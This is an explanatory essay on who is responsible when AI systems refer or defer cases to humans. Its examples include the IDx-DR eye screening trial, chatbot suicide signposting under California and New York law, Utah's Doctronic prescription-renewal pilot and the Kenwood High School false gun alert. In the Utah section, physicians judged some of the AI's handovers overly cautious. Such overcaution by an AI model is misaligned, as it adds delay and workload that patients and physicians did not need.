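# Who Must Follow Through When an AI System Refers or Defers a Decision to Humans

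## What a deferral is and what work it creates

Many organisations use AI systems to make or prepare decisions about people, but few of those systems settle every case. A system may pass a case to a human because it cannot decide, is not permitted to, or has detected something that only a person or a service can act on. Each handover creates work that somebody has to receive, take on and finish. Hospitals, banks, schools, operators of automated vehicles and chatbot companies all face this, under different names and rules.

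An eye test for people with diabetes illustrates most of the problem. Diabetes can damage the retina (diabetic retinopathy) and eventually cause blindness, and treatment works best early. In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of the retina for the disease without needing a clinician to interpret them. Staff at a primary-care office take two photographs of each eye and submit them. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues tested the software at ten such offices (*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, 2018). The final output for each participant was "more than mild disease detected", "more than mild disease not detected" or "insufficient image quality".

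"Disease detected" is a **referral**, in which the AI system reaches a finding and sends the case or the person to a human or a service for further action. "Insufficient quality" is a **deferral**, in which the AI system leaves the decision to a human, usually because it is unsure or not permitted to decide. In this case it cannot read the picture, so nobody yet knows whether the patient has the disease. **Handover** means either a referral or a deferral. A "not detected" result involves no handover that day, though the patient should come back in twelve months.

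Patients whose pictures the software can't read are easy to overlook. When the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018) announced the FDA's decision, it listed two possible results, one that calls for referring the patient and one that calls for rescreening in a year, and neither covers a patient without a result. Yet in the trial, 10 of the 33 patients without a result had the disease, about the same share as among patients whose pictures the software could read, so an unreadable picture is not evidence that the eye is healthy.

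The trial's counts show roughly how much work each output creates. Of 852 patients with a completed expert grading, the software reported disease in 238, no disease in 581 and no result in 33. A practice that counted only its deferrals would have missed the 238 referrals, nearly nine-tenths of its handovers. Abràmoff and colleagues had recruited extra high-risk patients, so an ordinary practice should expect fewer referrals. Unreadable pictures have become rarer with newer products. The FDA (2023) recorded results for about 99% of participants in a study of the rival system EyeArt, after staff had widened pupils where necessary. But staff who see a deferral once in a hundred patients get little practice in following it up, which may cause problems.

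Two other words overlap with these in everyday use. An **alert** is a message telling people about a case, which may or may not oblige the recipient to act. A copy of a positive eye report sent to a shared inbox is an alert, and whether anyone has to act on it depends on what the practice has agreed. **Escalation** means passing a case from one human to another with more authority or expertise, or to an outside body. A family doctor who gets a "no result" and sends the patient to an eye specialist has escalated the case. Engineers often also use "escalate" when a machine passes a case to a human, as *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does. The difference matters for responsibility because in an escalation between humans, the first person has already held the case and may still have duties towards it.

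### How a system comes to defer

The simplest arrangement is a fixed rule. In the eye trial, the operator had three attempts to take usable photographs. If the software rejected them all, the operator put in drops to widen the pupils and had three more attempts. If those failed too, the final output was "insufficient quality".

Fixed rules can also depend on the patient or the importance of the decision. In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025) propose routing cases by the type of task, the patient's clinical context, the importance of the decision, the system's confidence, and the known weaknesses of both the AI and the clinicians. A case then goes to the AI alone, to a clinician alone, or to a clinician who sees the AI's prediction. Under such a scheme, a tissue sample that the AI confidently labels abnormal would still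 go to a pathologist, because a mistake could seriously harm the patient.

With a confidence threshold, the system gives each answer a confidence score and sends answers below a cut-off to a person. How much work this makes depends on more than the system's accuracy. Chatrath and colleagues, who work mainly at the data company Scale AI, tested 16 AI agents on 750 clinical audits, with questions such as whether an intensive-care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Two of the agents, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5, were almost equally accurate alone, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet a target of 76% accuracy for human and AI together, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 of 29.6%. Over a thousand audits, clinicians would have to review 96 more cases with GPT-5.4. A hospital could not have predicted this difference from the two accuracy figures. Presumably Sonnet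 5's confidence scores picked out its wrong answers better than GPT-5.4's did.

The other approach is to learn the policy from data, including data on how well the human does. Researchers call this learning to defer. Chow had studied classifiers that could decline to answer as early as 1957, and Madras and colleagues in 2018 modelled what happens after the machine declines. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, then trained two functions together: a classifier that predicts, and a "rejector" that decides whether the classifier or the expert should predict. For a case x, the basic rule is:

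defer if P(human wrong | x) + c ≤ P(model wrong | x)

The term c is the added penalty for asking the human, in the same units as an error. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) includes such a penalty. When c is zero, the system defers whenever the expert is at least as likely as the model to be right, which *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) gives as the standard form of the rule.

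Suppose the model has a 20% chance of misreading a certain retinal picture and the available human reader has a 12% chance. With c at zero, the picture goes to the reader, since 0.12 is less than 0.20. If the clinic sets c at 0.10 to reflect the reader's time, adding it to the reader's chance of error gives 0.22, so the model keeps the case. The rule can also leave a case with a very unsure model. Suppose some pictures are so poor that the model is wrong 40% of the time and the reader 45%. A threshold of 70% confidence would send them to the reader, but the learned rule would leave them with the model whenever c is zero or above, because the reader is wrong more often.

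CoDoC (complementarity-driven deferral to clinical workflow), a medical system from Dvijotham and colleagues, belongs to the same line of work. It relies on the AI's prediction when the AI is confident and otherwise leaves the case entirely to clinicians. Jia and colleagues object that the stakes of decisions vary, so some need a human even when the AI is confident.

All of these methods are for choosing who answers. In the basic formula, the human is a function that takes a case and returns a label. Mou and colleagues remark that most existing methods "could just as well be applied to a black-box API", meaning a program that returns an answer on request. The formula doesn't account for an expert who is unavailable or who thinks the case belongs to another department. It also omits anything the expert must do after answering, such as telephoning the patient.

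Researchers have relaxed some of these assumptions. Mou and colleagues let the expert's accuracy change over time, citing a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity on mammograms (the share of cancer-free images they correctly cleared) fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning. DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025), in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, include a fixed cost for each expert in addition to the cost of errors. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, add a cost for cases waiting in a queue, although their experts always answer correctly. Such costs can make a system defer less often or at better moments, but they do not establish who has to answer or what happens to the patient if nobody does. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists "accountability ambiguity" among the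 risks of deferral in its impact statement.

### Who is involved

The **developer** is the organisation that builds the AI system (in the eye example, the company IDx). The **deployer** is the organisation that uses the system in the service it provides (here, the primary-care practice). One organisation can be both. The **receiver** is the person or role a case is handed over to, such as the practice's duty doctor. The **owner** is the person or role that must act on a case until it is closed or another owner accepts it. The **affected person** is the person the case is about (here, the patient).

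The receiver of a case often becomes its owner, but may not own it at first. A doctor with forty results in an inbox has received forty cases and may have taken on none of them. A receiver becomes the owner through **acceptance**, which means confirming that the case is now theirs. Delivery of a message is not enough. Somebody at the deployer must therefore own the case until the receiver accepts it. Software cannot be that owner, because an owner has to be a person or a role that people fill.

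The deployer also makes arrangements around the case, whether or not anyone writes them down:

- **Service scope** is what the deployer has undertaken to do with handed-over cases, for whom and at what hours.
- The **response window** is the time within which a human must act.
- The **default action** is what happens to the case if no human acts within that window.
- The **backlog** is the set of cases that have come over and that nobody has reviewed yet.

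An eye clinic that has never chosen a default action still has one. The patient goes home, and nothing happens until someone notices.

### The six steps after a handover

A case that leaves an AI system has six steps ahead of it.

| Step | What has happened | Who holds the case | How it can go missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent | The system or its operator has directed the case to a person or role | The deployer's staff member responsible for the system's output | The message fails or goes to the wrong place, or the operator takes "no result" for "nothing wrong" |
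| Received | The case has reached the receiver | Still the earlier owner | It sits unread in a shared inbox or arrives after hours |
| Accepted | The receiver has confirmed that the case is theirs | The receiver, now the owner | Two colleagues each assume the other took it, or a refusal never gets back to the sender |
| Decided | A human has answered the open question or judged the AI's finding | The owner | The owner waits for information that never comes, or goes off shift |
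| Acted on | Someone has done what the decision requires | The owner, even if others do the task | The decision is in the record but nobody books the treatment |
| Closed | The work is complete under a stated standard | Nobody | Staff close the file because a letter went out, with the patient still untreated |

A case may go through the steps in this table more than once, as with the patient whose pictures remain unreadable after the eyedrops. In its 2018 decision summary, available in Innolitics' online record of the device, *IDx-DR*, the FDA warns that such a patient may have sight-threatening retinopathy or another abnormality such as cataract, and should see an eye-care provider. The operator who first sees the output may have had only four hours of training and no earlier experience of eye photography, so can only pass it on. A family doctor in the practice accepts the case and decides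 that the patient needs a specialist. This decision is an escalation and starts the same steps again at the eye clinic, from "sent" to "accepted". The family doctor remains the owner until the eye clinic accepts the case.

A referral also needs a human decision, even though the AI system has already reached a finding. In the trial, 65 of the 238 patients the software flagged had mild disease or none, according to the expert grading. A specialist has to identify these patients and choose a treatment for the others.

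Another weak point is follow-up after a positive result. IDx-DR sends its output to the computer in the primary-care office, and the FDA's summary says the patient should be referred "immediately", without setting a number of days. The same summary says the doctor should review the result and advise the patient of the recommended referral. Federal regulations (eCFR) require the device's labelling to warn that it is critical to advise the patient to get follow-up care. Neither duty requires anyone to book the appointment or check that the patient went.

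So for a time, follow-up depends on the patient. The office may believe that the specialist has taken over the case when the specialist has never heard of the patient. Some patients drop out at this stage. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* reviews a randomised trial in which 64% of young people with an abnormal result in the AI group completed the follow-up with an eye-care provider. Whether the missed follow-ups among the other 36% count as the patients' own choice or as unfinished work depends on what the practice undertook to do and on its standard for **closure**, the point at which the work created by a handover is complete.

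The same uncertainty can arise in any row of the table, in a bank, a school or a clinic. What do the developer, the deployer, the receiver, the owner and the affected person each owe at each step?

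## What the service has undertaken to do with a deferred case

Each party's duties depend first on what the deployer has undertaken to do. A hospital that agrees to take a patient tonight has promised much more than a website operator that displays the hospital's phone number. If a deployer has never written down the scope of its service, staff, patients and sometimes courts have to infer it from what the service does and how the deployer advertises it.

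### Three undertakings

A deployer can undertake to **signpost** (give the person a number or an address), **transfer** (place the case with a receiver who accepts it), or **retain** (keep the case until it is closed).

When a patient's eye pictures show signs of diabetic retinopathy, a practice may signpost, transfer or retain the case. It signposts the case if it gives the patient an eye clinic's phone number. It transfers the case if it sends the clinic the pictures and stays responsible until the clinic confirms that it has accepted the patient. It retains the case if a nurse at the practice stays responsible until the patient has been treated, even though the clinic provides the treatment.

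| Undertaking | What the deployer has to do | Who owns the case afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Signpost | Give correct details that this person can use now, in a form they will notice | Nobody, unless the person makes contact and the service accepts the case |
| Transfer | Find a receiver, pass on enough information to act on, and keep the case until the receiver accepts it | The receiver |
| Retain | Keep a person or role on the case, check that others do their part, and finish the work to a stated standard | The deployer, until closure |

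Signposting takes little effort, and it protects privacy because the deployer doesn't have to tell anyone about the person. It may be enough for someone who only needs to know where to go. Problems start when a deployer describes one undertaking in words that suit another. "We will connect you with a specialist" could mean any of the three, and a frightened person will probably assume the most generous one.

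### When a user tells a chatbot about suicide

Chatbot companies face this choice on a large scale. In autumn 2025 OpenAI reported that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in any given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. NPR, in *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, applied that share to the 900 million users OpenAI claims and got about 1.35 million people a week. The estimate depends on the accuracy of OpenAI's detection and its user count.

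Giving each of those people one 20-minute conversation with a trained human would take 450,000 hours a week, or the full working week of more than 11,000 people. The cost of doing more is presumably one reason companies rely on signposting.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that the company trains ChatGPT to recognise signs of risk, encourage users to contact a trusted person or a professional, and connect them with local crisis resources, which in the United States include 988, the national suicide and crisis line. Holly Wilcox, who directs the Center for Suicide Prevention at the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health, also told NPR that AI tools do not connect people at risk to the right kind of help. She said someone who intends to die needs to be connected to a human who is trained to assess suicide risk and has the means to get them into care. Raila and Wilcox mean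 different things by "connect". ChatGPT signposts by giving the user a number, while Wilcox is asking for something closer to a transfer.

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, died by suicide in February 2025. She had told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts, and it had answered with a list of steps that included seeking professional help and calling 988. It is unclear whether she called. Neither her therapist nor her parents, with whom she was living, knew that she was suicidal. They could have taken the case on, but the chatbot left it to her to tell them. Telling them directly would have meant disclosing an adult's private conversations, which a company could hardly do without an existing rule about whom to tell and when.

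Signposting is the smallest of the three undertakings, but a service can still fail to do it. In October 2026 the nonprofit Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an "unacceptable risk". *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) reports that Common Sense Media found the chatbot did not reliably recommend a hotline or a professional in conversations about suicide, self-harm and some other dangers. The paper comes from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stricter law, but the finding is Common Sense Media's.

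A company can go further and alert a third person. When OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, it said that a small team of trained people would review signs that a teenager might be thinking of self-harm. If the team saw acute distress, it would contact the parents by email, text message and phone notification, unless they had opted out. OpenAI's staff are responsible for the case during the review, and sending an alert does not mean that anyone outside the company has accepted it. To transfer the case, the team would have to wait for a parent to answer and try someone else if none did. Common Sense Media's finding concerns what the chatbot recommends to teenagers, not whether such alerts reach parents. Alerts to parents of teenagers would not have covered Rottenberg, who was an adult.

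### What California and New York require

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies to companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. An operator may let such a chatbot engage with users only if the operator maintains a protocol for preventing suicidal content. The protocol must include a notification that refers users to a crisis service, such as a suicide hotline or text line, if they express suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The operator must also publish details of the protocol on its website.

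New York's law on AI companions, in force since 5 November 2025, is similar. *Prohibitions and requirements* (New York State Senate, 2025) bars anyone from operating an AI companion without a protocol to take "reasonable efforts for detecting and addressing" suicidal ideation or self-harm. At a minimum, the protocol must detect when a user expresses either and refer them to 988 or another suitable service.

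Both laws therefore require signposting. Neither explicitly requires the operator to contact the crisis service, wait for anyone to accept the case, or find out whether the user called. The word "addressing" in New York's law leaves some room to argue that more is required. If a user replies that they have already tried the hotline and nobody helped, showing the same number again does little to address the problem. But as Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws* points out, New York's law does not explain what is "reasonable" apart from the referral itself, so an operator cannot tell from the text whether it must do more, or how much.

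From 1 July 2027, California operators must report each year how many crisis notifications they issued in the previous calendar year. They must also describe their protocols for responding to suicidal ideation, and the state's Office of Suicide Prevention will publish data from the reports. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, an earlier draft would have required operators to report how many times they detected suicidal ideation, and would also have required regular independent audits. The final law includes neither requirement. A low count of notifications could mean that few users were in danger or that the chatbot missed many of them. A count of detections would at least have shown how often an operator noticed the danger and issued no referral. The number of notifications also does not show whether anyone went on to get help.

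California's AI companion law lets a person injured by a violation sue for an injunction, legal fees and damages of either the actual loss or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. In New York, the attorney general enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, as Mitrani explains in *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*. Users there cannot sue under the statute itself, according to Manatt's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*.

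### Whether offering help creates a duty to carry on

An older argument from the common law could reach further than these statutes. It rests on the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of American injury law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The Restatement doesn't bind courts, but they often follow it. Applied to a chatbot company, the argument runs like this:

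1. Ordinarily, nobody has a legal duty to rescue a stranger.
2. Section 323 sets out an exception. Anyone who undertakes a service for another person, paid or free, and should recognise that the service is necessary for that person's protection, must perform it with reasonable care. They are liable for physical harm if their carelessness increases the risk, or if the person comes to harm by relying on them.
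3. A company that detects suicidal users and responds to them has undertaken such a service. Its public statements and published protocol are evidence of what it undertook.
4. The company performed the service carelessly. Perhaps the hotline number was wrong, or its staff ignored a conversation that they had promised to review.
5. The carelessness increased the user's risk, or the user relied on the service and came to harm as a result.

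Steps 3 and 5 are the hardest to establish. On step 3, a company can answer that it undertook only to show a number, and did so. Step 5 requires evidence of what the user would otherwise have done. Rottenberg's mother, Laura Reiley, believes that without the chatbot her daughter would have revealed more to her friend, her therapist or her parents. A claimant could argue from such a belief that the chatbot increased the risk, but would still have to show that the harm came from careless performance rather than from the chatbot's mere existence. Rottenberg's parents chose not to sue, and a chat log cannot establish what she would have told other people.

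Section 324A suits alerts to parents better because it covers services provided to one person for the protection of another. Suppose a company offers to warn a mother if her son is in danger, and she checks on him less because she trusts the warning. If the company carelessly fails to send it, her son may come to harm because she relied on the company. The section also applies when the company has taken over a duty that its client already owed. A firm that watches for at-risk pupils on behalf of a school might have done this.

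According to the commentary on section 323, someone who starts to help for free may usually stop, unless the help has left the other person worse off. So showing a hotline number would not normally oblige a company to look after the user for weeks. A promise that a counsellor will call back tonight is more serious, because the user may stop looking for help elsewhere.

One objection is that such a duty penalizes companies that try to help. A company that offers no detection or help has undertaken nothing under section 323, so its lawyers may advise it to drop its parent alerts rather than risk sending one late. Defenders of the duty can reply that it requires only reasonable care, and that a company can limit its promise by describing it plainly. California and New York also prohibit companion chatbot companies from staying silent. SB 243 preserves duties under other laws, so complying with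 it does not by itself excuse carelessness.

That reply works for the basic referral, which a company can't lawfully withhold. It works less well for parent alerts and human reviewers, because neither law requires them and a company worried about liability could withdraw them. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a federal duty to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm to minors. The duty would apply whether or not a company had volunteered any help, so it would remove much of the incentive to do nothing for minors.

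### A scope written in advance: prescription renewals in Utah

Utah wrote down much of the scope before the service opened. In October 2025 the state signed an agreement with Doctronic, which offers an AI health assistant and video visits with doctors. For twelve months, the company's AI could renew prescriptions a licensed clinician had already written, and the state would not enforce certain licensing rules against it. The AI may not start a new medicine or change a dose. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed despite its title, includes a plan for cases the AI cannot handle.

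If pharmacy records show a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a provider licensed in Utah. A physician also decides cases that fall outside medical guidelines, are too complex or raise a safety concern. Patients can ask for a physician's review at any point, and a pharmacist who doubts a renewal can send it to one of Doctronic's physicians. But if the AI cannot confirm the patient's identity, match the name on the prescription or read its details, the patient gets only a technical support email address, which is signposting. This could happen to someone who is about to run out of blood-pressure tablets and has taken a blurred photograph of the bottle.

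In the agreement, the service promises "human review and decision-making" for cases that reach a physician. The agreement doesn't describe how a physician accepts a case or who is responsible for it if none does. Of the six steps after a handover, the promise extends as far as "decided", and the agreement is much less clear about "acted on" and "closed".

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that, in the pilot's early results, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and handed over the other 28%, for reasons that included complications and the need for new laboratory tests. Physicians agreed with 69% of those handovers and judged the rest overly cautious. So in about 19 of every 100 requests, both the AI and a physician thought a simple renewal was not appropriate. Fierce Healthcare cautions in *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill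 pilot program in Utah* that the sample was small and that Doctronic's own physicians supplied the data.

One of those 19 is a patient who needs a blood test before taking the medicine for another three months. Somebody has to order the test, read the result and decide on the prescription, but the agreement does not assign these tasks. The state's page on the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, adds that Doctronic's doctors will follow up with patients "as needed". This is the closest the state comes to describing retention, and it does not specify who decides when follow-up is needed. Utah's telehealth law also requires providers to be able to refer patients elsewhere when medically necessary. Under the agreement, the AI counts as meeting that requirement if it follows Doctronic's own protocol for handing cases over.

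The doctor who first prescribed the medicine can't fill the gap without knowing about it. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that the company does not alert primary-care doctors to renewals and leaves it to patients to inform them. It does send the refill data to Surescripts, a network other medical record systems can consult, but a record that a doctor could look up is weaker notice than an alert. In slides on the pilot's early data, the State of Utah listed better requirements for continuity of care and health records among its improvements.

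On 20 April 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter calling for the programme's immediate suspension. They warned that patients who keep renewing without an assessment may stay on outdated or unsuitable treatment for months or years. A renewal request can prompt a doctor to reconsider the whole treatment. If the service undertakes only to renew, that opportunity may be lost, even when every renewal follows the service's own rules.

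The state replied a day later, in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), that a physician reviews every renewal in the first phase. The AI also asks patients about side effects and whether the medicine still works, and patients can get only a limited number of refills before they must see a clinician. These safeguards answer part of the complaint, but the physician review before each renewal is temporary. Under the original agreement, physicians would check renewals for the first 250 patients before the prescriptions reached the pharmacy, renewals for the next 1,000 patients afterwards, and then only a monthly sample of 5–10%. The state later tightened the first step by requiring 250 filled prescriptions in each group of medicines before that group can move on. In August 2026 the pilot was still in its first phase, so the board's concern applies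 mostly to the later phases.

### Opening hours and people outside the scope

An AI system can take requests at night, when the humans behind it may be asleep. Utah's AI office has received favourable comments about Doctronic's round-the-clock availability, but the agreement sets no hours for the physicians who receive its cases. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* promises patients in any active pilot 24-hour access to request a free video consultation with a physician. This is valuable, especially as Doctronic's ordinary video visits cost $39, but a patient who requests a consultation at night may still have to wait for a physician to answer. A deployer whose staff work only by day should tell night-time users so and explain what they can do before morning. A deployer that signposts also has to check the hours of the service it points to.

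Scope also determines whom a service turns away. Doctronic's patients must verify that they are in Utah, and its list of about 190 medicines excludes ADHD drugs and injectables, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. The state excludes emergency care and patients in unstable condition from all its clinical pilots. These limits are sensible, but people who fall outside them still need care, sometimes more urgently than those within them.

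Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that August AI, another refill service and one of Utah's newer pilots, serves only stable adults and screens them for suicidality. A patient whom the screening flags needs help more urgently than she needs a refill. Another newer pilot, Nolla Health's acne treatment system, "automatically blocks or escalates" patients such as minors, pregnant women and people with severe acne, according to the state's AI office. A blocked patient has to start again somewhere else, perhaps without knowing where, while a patient whose case goes to a physician has at least reached someone who can decide. A written scope should specify which of these happens to each excluded group, and the service should immediately tell anyone it blocks that it has done so and where else they can go.

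California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, excludes bots that a business uses only for customer service, as well as some video-game characters and voice assistants. It therefore doesn't cover a bank customer who tells a debt-repayment chatbot that he wants to die, although other legal duties may still apply. He is unlikely to know how the law defines a companion chatbot, and the bank needs to decide beforehand what happens to a message like his.

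## When a case counts as received

A bank might decide that every chatbot message about suicide goes to a trained member of staff. If the message then lands in the inbox of somebody on holiday, the bank has sent the case but nobody has taken it on. Acceptance, which makes the receiver the owner, normally comes after three other steps:

- **Delivery**: the message reaches the receiver's phone, inbox or screen.
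- **Reading**: the receiver opens the message and takes in its content.
- **Acknowledgement**: the receiver tells the sender that they have seen it.

A computer can log that a message was delivered and opened, but not that the reader understood it. People often confuse acknowledgement with acceptance because they use the same words for both. "Got it" can mean "I've seen this" or "leave it with me", and a sender who mistakes the first for the second will stop worrying about a case that nobody has taken on.

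### When the sender can stop

Under a **sending rule**, the duty passes to the receiver when the message goes out. Under an **acceptance rule**, as in a transfer, the duty stays with the sender until someone accepts the case.

Suppose a primary-care practice faxes an eye clinic about a patient with diabetic retinopathy late on a Friday, and the clinic's fax machine is out of paper. Under the sending rule, the clinic is now responsible for a patient it has never heard of, and nobody who knows about her has to do anything more. Under the acceptance rule, the practice is still responsible for her on Monday, notices that no reply has come, and phones the clinic. Only the practice can notice the missing reply, because the clinic doesn't know to expect her.

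The sending rule has practical advantages, though, because a sender can comply without the receiver's help and prove it from a log. Under the acceptance rule, a slow or unwilling receiver can keep the sender responsible for a case indefinitely, and an organisation that hands over thousands of cases a day can't phone about each one. A sensible compromise is to require acceptance only when delay could do serious harm, which is roughly what medicine does with test results.

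### How hospitals hand over a dangerous test result

A critical result is a test result that suggests a patient may come to serious harm unless someone acts quickly. US federal regulations require a laboratory that finds an imminently life-threatening result to immediately alert whoever requested the test. The 2024 National Patient Safety Goals of the Joint Commission, which accredits many US hospitals, required those hospitals to write down which results count as critical, who reports them to whom, and how quickly. The College of American Pathologists, which inspects laboratories, expects staff who phone a critical result to have the listener read it back.

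Say a laboratory measures a patient's potassium at 7 mmol/L, high enough to stop the heart. The technician phones the ward, gives the patient's name and the figure, and asks the nurse to repeat both. The technician then records the nurse's name and the time. If nobody answers, the technician hasn't finished, and the hospital's procedure should specify whom to try next. A normal potassium result goes into the record without a call.

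Strictly, the read-back only acknowledges that the nurse heard the number correctly, not that she will see to the treatment. It works almost as well as acceptance because the ward is already looking after the patient and the nurse has a standing duty to tell the doctor. An AI referral often goes to people who aren't already responsible for the patient, such as an eye clinic that has never met her. A receptionist there who reads her name back correctly hasn't agreed that the clinic will see her, so the clinic still has to accept the referral.

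Opening a message is weak evidence that someone will act on it. In *Timely Follow-up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting*, Singh and colleagues (2009) tracked 1,196 electronic alerts about abnormal scans at a US veterans' hospital. Clinicians had not opened 18.1% of them after two weeks. Timely follow-up was missing for 7.3% of opened alerts and 9.7% of unopened ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Follow-up failed much less often when the radiologist had also spoken to someone. But radiologists chose when to phone and may have done so about the most alarming scans, so the study can't show how much the calls themselves helped.

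### The gun alert at Kenwood High School

Baltimore County Public Schools in Maryland uses software from the company Omnilert that searches security-camera footage for objects resembling firearms. *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026) explains that Omnilert's monitoring staff review what the software flags and forward the alerts they can't dismiss. The district's safety staff then either cancel each alert or validate it and call the police.

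On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, aged 16, was waiting outside Kenwood High School with three friends after football practice. He had a bag of Doritos. Most of the times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025). IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* reports the dispatch time from a complaint the four students later filed.

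| Time | What happened | State of the case |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends an alert for review | Waiting for the district's safety staff |
| 7:05–7:06 | Two district safety officials and a police liaison officer review the alert and cancel it | Closed |
| 7:17 | The principal, unaware of the cancellation, reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school. He calls the local precinct because it is after hours | Open again, by another route |
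| 7:21 | Police dispatch officers | With the police |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives | A report of "a suspicious person with a weapon" |

Allen told WMAR-2 News, a Baltimore television station, that about eight police cars pulled up and officers came out with their guns pointed at him. They made him kneel and handcuffed him. According to the complaint, they also handcuffed and searched his three friends. They found no gun.

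The Banner, a local news outlet, reports, citing the state investigation, that fifteen people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the county police. According to the complaint, an automated cancellation notice went to the same people, so the principal probably had the cancellation on her phone when she reported the alert. She told investigators she had opened the text message, followed its link to the video, and paused to enlarge the image. She noticed the cancellation only after trying to contact safety staff and hearing from the police that they had cleared the school grounds.

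Both the district and the state's investigators concluded that the principal didn't know about the cancellation. The students' lawyer, Lon Engel, says she overrode it and asks whether she had the authority to do that, but overriding a decision normally requires knowing about it.

### What the inspector general found

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated after several complaints and reported in November 2025. It found no bias in the software, which it said responds to objects and not to a person's race or gender. It also found that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, with an object extending slightly beyond his fingers, and not to the crisp packet alone. Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, still suspects bias. Davis also asks whether the principal would have called the authorities about white students, which no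 one can determine from a finding about software.

Several findings concerned the people who received the alert:

- Enlarging the picture on a phone could lead someone to overlook the cancellation message.
- The district's procedures allowed staff to pass cancelled alerts to the police as if they were still active.
- Once the police are involved, the district loses control over the alert.
- Staff said that administrators had received in-person training before the system went live, but the office could not verify this because nobody produced attendance logs.

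UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which summarises reporting by Ars Technica, adds that the principal had received no Omnilert training. It also says that her message to the resource officer warned that the object might not be a weapon. If so, that warning was lost before the first officer arrived, since the district says he was responding to a report of a person with a weapon.

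The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people get alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so that everyone sees an alert in the same format, and train executive staff and police twice a year. The district said it would adopt the recommendations. It had already retrained all administrators and its police partners that November and reminded school resource officers of the after-hours procedure. It also said the report affirmed its account of the incident.

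The district had mostly provided training and reminders, which depend on a principal remembering the right procedure on the rare evening when she believes there is a gunman outside. Changing who gets the alert, or how it looks, would help even if she forgot.

The students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026. They want damages and an order stopping the district from using such systems until it has adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff, according to *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents them. No court has ruled on the allegations.

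### Alerts for action and alerts for awareness

An **action alert** requires its recipient to do something, while an **awareness alert** only keeps them informed. At Kenwood, the alert was an action alert for the district's safety staff, who had to validate or cancel it. The district says other administrators and staff receive alerts and cancellations "for awareness purposes". A principal with a concern should contact the central safety office, which decides whether to call the police.

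That distinction is much clearer in a protocol than on a phone. A principal who gets a picture of a possible gun outside her school will find it hard to treat as background information, and few people would blame her for acting if the gun were real. The message itself would need to show her that someone else is already dealing with it and whether they have made a decision.

The district could avoid the problem by telling principals about an alert only after its staff have reviewed it, which took about two minutes at Kenwood. Dmitry Sokolowski, who founded the rival company VOLT AI, told The Banner that at his company a person decides whether a flagged event is real before the school or a 911 centre hears about it. He was promoting his own product, and Omnilert also has people check alerts before sending them on. Its monitoring staff approved and forwarded the Kenwood image, so a human check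 does not guarantee that an alert is correct.

Waiting is dangerous if the gun is real, because the principal may need those two minutes to lock the doors. So she is not just an awareness recipient. The district could give her an action, such as "keep everyone inside until you hear from us", while leaving the decision to call the police with the safety office. One alert can include different tasks for different people, as long as each person can see which task is theirs.

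### Why a cancellation has to travel as far as the alert

Omnilert told WMAR-2 News that everyone who received the alert had been notified of the cancellation, and that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". Under a rule that only requires sending the notice, Omnilert would have had nothing more to do. But the notice didn't change what the principal believed. A cancellation is itself a handover message, because it is meant to make people stop, and anyone who hasn't read it will carry on responding to the alert.

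Asking all fifteen recipients to acknowledge every cancellation would be tedious, especially as the district's staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023. It would be better to change the original alert so that anyone who opens the link or enlarges the picture sees "cancelled at 7:06" across it. Moving to the app may do this if the app shows the status next to the image.

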